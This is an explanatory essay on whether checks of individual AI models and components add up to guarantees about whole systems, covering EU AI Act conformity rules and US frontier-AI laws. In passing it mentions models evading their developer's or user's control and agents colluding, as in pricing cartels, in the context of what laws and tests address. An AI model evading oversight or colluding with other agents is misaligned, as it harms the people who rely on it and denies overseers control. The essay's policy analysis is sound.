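# Certifying AI models one at a time, and the case for compositional guarantees

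## What is certified, and what does it mean for a guarantee to compose?

An AI model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or an X-ray into a probability of disease. Almost everyone uses models as part of an AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface, written instructions, data, filters and tools. Tools are ordinary software that the model can call to look up information or carry out a task. An agent is a system that takes actions through tools over several steps to reach a goal. A system's components are its separately supplied parts, and the integrator is the company that assembles them and puts the system into use. Very often the integrator has made few of the components itself.

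Most checks of AI look at the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which about 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. This imbalance matters because a finding about a part only sometimes holds for the whole product. A compositional guarantee is a guarantee about a whole system that follows from guarantees about its components and from the way they connect. Whether an AI product can have one depends on exactly what people checked and on how combining the components affects the checked property.

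### Evaluation, audit, certification and conformity assessment

An evaluation tests what a model or system can do or tends to do. Testers ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers, hire specialists to coax forbidden advice out of it, or compare how well people perform a task with and without its help. The result is a measurement, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as passing.

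ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as a process for gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements must exist before the audit starts. The definition allows internal audits, but in AI governance the word usually implies an examiner other than the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for such outsiders to use non-public information to verify the safety claims of leading AI companies and compare company practice with standards. Outside assessors vary in how independent they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) points out that a developer may still control which systems an assessor examines and what questions the assessor may ask.

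Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined object meets a defined standard. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by third parties; a provider's statement about its own product is called a declaration. Every certificate has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate. According to a note in the ISO/IEC standard, a certificate does not by itself give anyone a contractual or other legal guarantee, which buyers could easily miss.

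In the same vocabulary, conformity assessment is the general term for any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection or certification. European Union law uses the term for the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the law's requirements. For some products, the provider carries out that procedure itself.

By these definitions, "model-level certification" is often a loose name for checking models one at a time, since many of the schemes people have in mind issue no certificate. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute argued that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. It offered a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses instead. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine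 how the parts of AI systems fit together and found 58. Only 3.4% of those produced a standard or certificate, and discussion of certification was mostly hypothetical. They conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

AI models may eventually be certified. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen and two co-authors, Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) describes American proposals for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims, alongside proposals for audits of particular uses and for government approval before release. For now, according to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors the companies pick. That slightly overstates the case, since the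 British institute runs its own tests, but much of the evidence does come from the companies' own results.

### Four objects of examination

An examiner also has to choose what to examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes combining three kinds of audit. A model audit assesses the trained network before anyone builds on it, for example by examining its training data and its scores on standard tests. An application audit assesses a finished product built on the model, so it examines the system. A governance audit assesses the developer's procedures for running projects, assigning responsibility and deciding on releases, rather than the technology itself.

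Certificates most typically cover procedures. In *What is certification?* (2021), the International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of the bodies that vet certifiers, associated certification above all with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality. An AI company can truthfully advertise such a certificate for its information security, but a customer would be wrong to read it as a statement about how the company's chatbot behaves.

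A fourth possible object of certification is a population of interacting AI systems, which may have different owners and which exchange messages or act on the same environment. Davis and colleagues give the example of a commercial language model that summarises patient records for a second system, which predicts clinical risk and so influences treatment. In the literature they reviewed, auditors of such chains mostly assessed the upstream model and the downstream deployment separately, and model providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace what passed between them.

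The same thing can be a system to one examiner and a component to another. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe an online service that screens posts for banned content. An outside auditor may treat it as a complete application. A developer who plugs it into a website sees one component, and the company that runs it sees a model, filters, and queues of posts awaiting human review. So there is no natural level at which to examine AI, and examiners have to specify each time what they are examining.

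Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one object and draws a conclusion about another. Davis and colleagues found an instance in published research. An audit described as covering systems that classify skin cancer reported only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity, the share of real cancers that it flags. Sensitivity is useful to a clinic, but it doesn't measure whether the clinic's photographs resemble those in the test or what a hurried doctor does with a flag.

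### A refund assistant

An online shop, for example, might want to handle refunds automatically. It buys access to a language model, connects the model to one tool that reads customer records and another that makes payments, and adds a second agent, supplied by a delivery firm, that answers queries about parcels. As the integrator, the shop writes the model's instructions and the software that carries messages between the parts.

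| Part | Who supplies it | Who can see how it works | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | An AI company, over the internet | The AI company | The AI company, which may update or withdraw it |
| Customer-records tool | A database firm | The database firm; the shop sees the records and settings | The database firm for the code, the shop for access rights |
| Payment tool | A payment company | The payment company | The payment company; the shop sets some limits |
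| Delivery agent | The delivery firm, using a model from yet another company | The delivery firm, in part | The delivery firm |
| Instructions and connecting software | The shop | The shop | The shop |

The arrangement is invented, but ones like it are common. Neumann and Singh describe a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's computers, while a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge and the user's own settings adjust it further. Each party can generally see and control only what it manages. This lack of control can disrupt a business. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form.

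Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she has posted it back. The connecting software sends her message and the shop's instructions to the model. The model outputs a request to the records tool, which returns her order and its price. It then outputs a query to the delivery agent about whether the parcel has come back, and the agent replies in plain sentences. Finally, the model outputs an instruction to pay, and the payment tool executes it.

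Suppose also that every bought part has passed a check. The AI company found that in 99% of test conversations, its model followed the instructions of the business using it. An auditor confirmed that the records tool releases records only to accounts with permission. A certifier attested that the payment tool carries out each valid instruction once, sends the money to the card used for the purchase, and never refunds more than the original charge. The delivery firm's tests showed that its agent correctly reported where parcels were. But the shop wants an assistant that refunds everyone who is entitled to a refund and nobody else, and none of the four examiners checked for that. Nobody examined the connecting software either, which determines what text goes where.

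### What happens to a property when parts join

Some properties carry over unchanged from the parts to the whole. If every ingredient of a stew is vegetarian, so is the stew, however the cook combines them. Likewise, if every part of the refund assistant, including the connecting software, processes data only on computers in France, then so does the whole assistant, and nobody has to test the finished product for this.

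Other properties carry over at a cost that one can calculate. Four parcels of under ten kilos each do not make a load of under ten kilos, but the load does weigh less than forty, and a van driver can plan with that number. Waiting times add up in the same way when components run one after another. So, with care, do error rates. If each of the assistant's four bought parts makes a mistake in at most 1% of refund cases, then at most 4% of cases contain a mistake by any of them. This bound holds whether or not the mistakes tend to coincide. (If they are independent, and each part errs in exactly 1% of cases, the figure is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.)

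The sum limits how often the assistant goes wrong only if three conditions hold. First, the 1% must describe the cases that a part meets inside the assistant, which may differ from those in its test. Second, the 1% must cover a whole case, not a single step. If the model takes twenty steps to settle one refund and can err in 1% of steps, its own share of the bound is already 20%, and at a hundred steps the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Third, someone must have shown that the assistant goes right whenever all its parts do. Otherwise, the sum limits only how often some part makes a mistake by its own standard.

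Other properties of components do not carry over to the combined system. A patient may tolerate each of two medicines alone but fall ill from taking both. Separate trials of the medicines will not predict this, because neither trial tests the interaction. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical software equivalent, a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types that she is feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and a model writes a reply to match. Her moment of stress ends up as a formal report on file. Yet the database and the reply-writing model each do roughly what their makers intended, and even the classifier's label is easier to understand given her earlier messages.

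Neumann and Singh compare such cases to a blended soup. A person can lift a tomato out of a salad, but nobody can say which ingredient makes a blended soup taste wrong, and the fault may lie in the combination. They allow that some combinations of components stay separable, and even a soup has some properties that follow from its ingredients. It is vegetarian if they all are, and it weighs what they weigh together, but a list of ingredients doesn't settle its taste. Whether AI components compose therefore depends on the particular property and the way the parts are joined.

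Let P₁ to P₄ be the four findings about the bought parts, and let Q be a property the shop wants the whole assistant to have. The shop's question is then whether P₁ to P₄, together with a description of how the parts connect, imply Q, only a weaker version of Q with a worse number in it, or neither.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* calls evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure "notoriously difficult" to construct. Even if every check did so, the answer would still depend on Q. For example, "no customer gets back more than she paid" follows from the finding about the payment tool alone, provided that all refunds go through that tool. This guarantee would hold even if the model misread every message it received.

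The payment tool's certificate doesn't help guarantee that "no customer gets a refund for goods she kept", because a payment instruction can be valid even when the refund is undeserved. For this guarantee, the shop depends on the records, the delivery agent's answer and how the model interprets both. The model's 99% came from test conversations, and if those contained no messages from other companies' agents, nobody knows whether the figure holds for a model that receives them. The finding therefore depends on a condition that the assistant may not meet. Computer scientists write such conditions down as an assume-guarantee contract, a statement that a component will do one thing provided that its surroundings satisfy another. Brundage and colleagues ask for something similar in audits of AI companies, where findings would come with explicit assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop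 holding.

The model itself still has to be checked. A shop cannot argue for the second guarantee without some knowledge of how often its model follows instructions, and it has no way to inspect the model. Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a false dichotomy, because some problems, such as where the training data came from, are best dealt with upstream. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system it builds on.

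## What does European Union law examine, the model or the system?

European Union law has separate rules for models and systems. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One part places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and another on companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law therefore regulates the agent and the model separately, and a different company may be responsible for each. For the refund assistant, the AI company would be responsible for the language model and the shop for the assistant.

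The Act calls the responsible company the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines a provider as a company that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An integrator can therefore be a provider even if it made almost none of the parts. The shop is also a "deployer" because it uses the assistant in its business.

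EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems and changed some of the rules on what suppliers owe to the companies that build on their products.

### Models: duties without a certificate

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53, the provider must document what the model can and cannot do, partly for companies that will build it into their own systems. Under Article 55, providers must also evaluate models with systemic risk, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if it is powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale.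 According to Nannini and colleagues, this category includes models whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and any others that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet these duties. Commitment 8 concerns the provider's organisation rather than the model, so checking it would require a governance audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

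A provider that does all of this gets neither a certificate nor a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a product meets the law because it follows an official technical standard. Only harmonised standards can confer this presumption, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, but the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models and points providers to the Code instead.

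### Systems: conformity assessment, often by the provider

The Act's most demanding rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the law on toys, if that law requires an outside assessment. Alternatively, its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas that include recruitment, education, credit and border control.

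Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so the same model can be used in a high-risk system and in one with very few duties. Providers have some control over how they describe that purpose, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a clause excluding high-risk uses will not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

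Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and analyse foreseeable risks. Other articles cover matters such as record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The conformity assessment covers all these requirements and applies to the system as a whole, including any models and tools inside it.

However, providers often check their own systems. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, a compliance firm's summary of Article 43, they use this procedure, called internal control, for seven of the eight Annex III areas. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside assessor that the authorities have approved. Without such standards, the provider must use a notified body.

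Internal control therefore ends in a declaration by the provider rather than a certificate. The provider then puts the CE mark on the system. The mark on a recruitment system, for example, doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has examined it.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The model's general abilities, with more duties for systemic risk | The purpose the provider intends |
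| Main duties | Document the model; for systemic risk, also evaluate, mitigate and report incidents | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight, monitor the system after sale |
| Who examines | Mainly the provider | The provider for most Annex III uses; an outside body for some biometric systems and for Annex I products |
| What the provider gets | No certificate | A declaration and CE mark, with a certificate only where an outside body takes part |
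| When the duties start | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

The Act's duties for models have applied since 2025, with enforcement since August 2026, but no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but were delayed because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Some rules for systems already apply, including bans on certain practices and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

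Even after 2028, the AI Act would probably not require the shop's refund assistant to be assessed, so nobody would have to check whether it refunds the right people. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by what they do, and their entry for customer service describes almost exactly this product, an agent that looks up orders, writes replies and processes refunds. They find that such an agent is subject to the transparency rules and data protection law, but is high-risk only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

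### Where agents fit

The AI Act does not define an agent. The AI Act Service Desk's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the Commission's help site, argues that no definition is necessary. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. The page adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, so the rules for models take some account of what people will build with them. But the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

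The European Commission went further in the draft guidelines on high-risk systems that it published on 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 75, the Commission would treat a product made of several AI systems as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The paragraph explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking pieces.

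This worry is practical because the Act exempts some modest tools. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk category if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The draft gives the example of software that converts scanned visa documents to text and files them in fixed folders. A company could try to build an entire visa-screening product out of such tools and claim the exemption for each.

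Suppose the online shop starts letting customers pay in instalments and has the assistant decide who qualifies. One AI tool sorts the customer's past orders into categories, the delivery agent reports how often she has returned parcels, and the language model turns this into a score. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list. The sorting tool might look procedural by itself, but under the draft it loses its exemption because the tools' outputs jointly shape the decision. The shop would have to assess the arrangement as one high-risk system. The draft makes no exception for parts that another company runs, so the assessment would seem to include the delivery agent's contribution.

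Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A feature that tells customers where their parcels are could qualify. Paragraph 90 is harder to reconcile with this because it denies the exemption to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the linked actions must serve a high-risk purpose. It also cites paragraph 72, on the meaning of "natural persons", where the drafters presumably meant 75. A company that wants to attach a simple document sorter to an agent can't tell from this text whether the sorter would keep its exemption.

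DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) concludes that companies cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting functions, though the firm expects arguments over what counts as material influence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its blog WSGR Data Advisor, gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. The Commission would treat the agents and that system together.

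The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still presents them as a draft awaiting adoption. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year, but the Commission had not published a final version by early December.

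### Does the Act assume that safe parts make a safe whole?

European Union law has separate rules for models and systems, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to the finished system. The system's provider has to meet them whoever made the parts, and it isn't enough for the model and each tool to pass separately. If the shop's credit scorer treats customers unfairly, the shop can't defend itself by saying that its model supplier followed the Code of Practice. The draft guidelines would also stop a provider from assessing the parts separately and declaring each one harmless.

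The Act does rely on a different assumption, that each provider can meaningfully assess risks within its own scope of control. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Quebec AI institute Mila who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, identifies this assumption in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. It is reasonable for the credit scorer, because the shop chose the parts, wrote the software that connects them, and can test the whole system before any customer encounters it.

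The assumption is much weaker when agents from different providers interact. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has her own shopping agent. It asks the delivery agent about the return, and the delivery agent replies that it has issued a label. The shopping agent then tells the shop's assistant that the return is "registered", and the assistant pays the refund, although the kettle is still in the customer's kitchen. Each of the three agents comes from a different company. No agent or combination of agents has a high-risk purpose, so paragraph 75 of the draft does not apply. Each company must disclose that people are dealing with an AI, but the Act does not require any of them to assess what the three agents do together.

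An agent that wrongly refunds a kettle does little harm, and legislators had good reason not to require a conformity assessment for it. Nugteren worries that many such agents could create collective risks, or could influence high-risk decisions made later in the chain, without any provider having to investigate. The criticism that the Act neglects composition is therefore strongest for products outside the high-risk category, which legislators considered fairly harmless individually.

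### What suppliers owe the integrator

A provider that must answer for a whole system needs to know about the parts it bought. Article 25 is the main provision on this. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list, which removed any doubt that the requirement covers the shop's agreement with the AI company.

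Suppliers are exempt if they release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The supplier of a free and open-source library that passes messages between agents therefore does not have to sign an agreement with the integrator that uses it.

Article 25 also covers companies that turn an existing product into a high-risk one. If the shop had bought a finished customer-service chatbot and used it for credit scoring, the shop would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original maker would then have to cooperate. Since the amendment, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, giving access for testing, and informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes".

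That last item, a list of known failures, comes close to what an integrator needs to reason from parts to whole, because it at least partly describes the conditions under which a component works. But the original maker can escape the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. The rule on written agreements doesn't mention limitations or failure modes. It leaves the parties to work out what information is necessary, and a large AI company and a small firm may disagree about that. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

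*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act lays down. The shop's delivery agent, for instance, runs on a model from a company the shop has no dealings with. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation, according to a footnote in the European Commission's draft.

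### What happens when something changes

The Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

A system made of bought parts can change without any action by the business using it. Suppose the AI company updates the language model inside the shop's credit scorer. If the shop planned for updates in its first assessment and showed how it would check them, it can keep using the scorer under that assessment. Otherwise, the assessment no longer holds if the new model scores people differently enough to affect compliance.

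The definition works less well for changes outside the system. It refers to a change "to an AI system", so if another company's neighbouring agent starts to behave differently, the system is legally unmodified, even if it now behaves worse.

Agents can also change gradually, for instance by storing memories of past tasks. Nugteren objects that the definition treats modifications as separate events, and asks for guidance on when continuous adaptation calls for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

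Monitoring after sale should reveal some changes in a system's surroundings. Article 72(2), as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. "Where relevant", they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to other devices and software. This is probably the Act's clearest provision for systems that pass their assessment but still cause problems when they interact with others. It is hard to say how much work the analysis will require, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

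### Testing a model for how it behaves in company

The Code of Practice addresses interaction between AI systems as part of assessing the model. According to Nugteren, providers of systemic-risk models must test for tendencies that include collusion and miscoordination. Collusion means that agents coordinate in ways that harm others, as when two pricing agents keep prices high. Miscoordination means that agents with compatible goals still get in each other's way. The Code also lists interaction with other AI systems among the relevant capabilities and mentions techniques for making "ecosystems" of agents safe.

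Nugteren argues that such tests measure the tendencies of individual models and cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. This seems a little too strong, because a tester can put several copies of a model together, or pair it with a competitor's model, and watch what happens. But the provider learns only about the partners and situations in the test, and the refund assistant will meet agents that did not exist when the AI company did its testing. Nugteren accepts that no provider can test against every possible partner, and notes that this leaves the provider of a high-risk system in an awkward position under Article 9. As more agents from different companies work together, the provider will find it harder to claim that the risks were unforeseeable.

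### Gaps between providers

Nugteren's diagnosis has three parts. The underlying problem is emergent risk, meaning harm that arises when agents interact, even though each is safe by its own provider's standards. Nugteren quotes the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Computer scientists have proved a version of this claim for software components, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems are compatible with it. The trouble comes from combining emergent risk with the other two parts, which concern who can see an interaction and who is told about it.

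Each provider sees only its own system's part in an exchange. Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and applicants start using agents to write their applications. If the ranking system began to favour letters written by one model, Article 72(2) would oblige its provider to investigate. But the provider has only the letters, and the companies behind the applicants' agents have no duty to help. Nugteren finds no mechanism in the Act through which providers would share such findings. The agreements under Article 25 don't help here because they bind suppliers, and the makers of the applicants' agents supply nothing to the employer.

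Incident reporting has a similar problem. The provider of a systemic-risk model reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system reports to a national authority. When a model's tendencies and an integrator's choices both contribute to an accident, the relevant facts go to different offices. If several systems were involved, each provider reports what it finds in its own logs. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to, so a provider must still report when another agent was the direct cause. Nugteren complains that no authority receives all the facts, and that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports gives users and researchers no way to report patterns they notice from outside.

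Even full logs might not show what caused a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method named the agent responsible for a group's failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the accuracy figures are likely out of date. The experts' difficulty is more telling because it suggests that some failures have no single cause.

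This is a legal analysis, and Nugteren cites no accident that the Act's authorities have already mishandled. The brief's main example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, and financial regulators, not AI regulators, dealt with the consequences. Nugteren also does not want the AI Act to cover everything. If pricing agents behave like a cartel, for example, competition law may be the better instrument.

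## What do rules and certificates outside the European Union examine?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These laws apply to the companies that train the models and, unlike the EU's AI Act, have no rules for finished systems. An American version of the online shop would therefore have no duties under them when it built its refund assistant. The shop could learn something about its model from what the AI company has to publish. For anything more, it would have to rely on the federal government's voluntary schemes or on certificates that it or its suppliers choose to pay for.

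### State laws on frontier developers

California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

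The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the company's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes errors such as wrongly refunding a kettle.

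Legislators listed ten topics that a framework has to address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but they let each developer set those thresholds.

Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. These uses and restrictions are probably the most useful part for the shop, because they come closest to describing the conditions in which the developer expects the model to work. But the developer doesn't have to explain under what conditions its test results hold. The shop might learn that the model refused to help with weapons when tested, but not whether it had access to any tools during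 those tests.

The legislators clearly expected other companies to build on these models. They defined deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or "combination with other software". They also excluded from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Suppose an integrator connects a frontier model to tools for scanning networks and leaves it running, and the combined system disables a chain of hospitals. The harm could count towards catastrophic risk if the model chose the targets and wrote the attack, but not if a faulty scanning tool did the damage and would have done it without the model. Cases in between are harder to judge because the law doesn't define a material contribution.

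New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) include transparency requirements, reporting and developer disclosure, but no audit. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

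According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), advocates pushed for mandatory outside audits in both states, but the provisions did not become law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop. Those auditors would have assessed whether developers followed their own safety protocols, rather than whether a given model was safe.

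### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

Law firms describe this audit differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first to require "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit. The statute supports the second description. Under section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include writing, implementing and complying with a frontier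 AI framework.

Suppose the AI company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to plan cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a certain level. The auditor would check whether the company ran the tests and added safeguards where required. It would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff were in charge and had enough authority. But the statute doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or to judge whether the company chose a sensible threshold. The auditor's recommendations also concern how the company could better ensure compliance. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass the audit by following it.

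The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit", so Illinois will have a kind of certificate. The audit will cover a company's conduct over a period, so Mökander and colleagues would class it as a governance audit. The certificate is still useful to a shop, which has no other way to find out whether its supplier runs the tests it advertises. The audit will also examine the models indirectly, since much of the evidence of compliance will be records of tests on them.

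Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may impose security rules such as limits on taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security.

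A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time and at most $3 million after that. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the Act, so the shop could not use it to sue the AI company for ignoring its framework.

So the shop could conclude from a clean report that its supplier had substantially kept its promises about catastrophic risk. But it would learn almost nothing about whether the model follows refund instructions, let alone what happens when the model reads a message from the delivery firm's agent.

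### Federal review before release

The federal government has looked at individual models more directly, though outsiders know little about how. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June, which led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before their release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from a progressive think tank, says officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

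The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch it broadly.

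The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The sequence suggests that a company would be unwise to refuse a request. It is weaker evidence about what the government examines, because an export control restricts access to a model without showing how officials tested it.

This secrecy is the shop's main difficulty. The shop could infer from the launch of GPT-5.6 that officials no longer objected to a broad release, but without published criteria it couldn't tell which risks they had considered or whether they had tested the model with tools attached. Even a thorough, public review would take place before release, when most integrators haven't yet built anything on the model. Reviewers can connect the model to sample tools, but they can't test the shop's connecting software because it doesn't exist yet.

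### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

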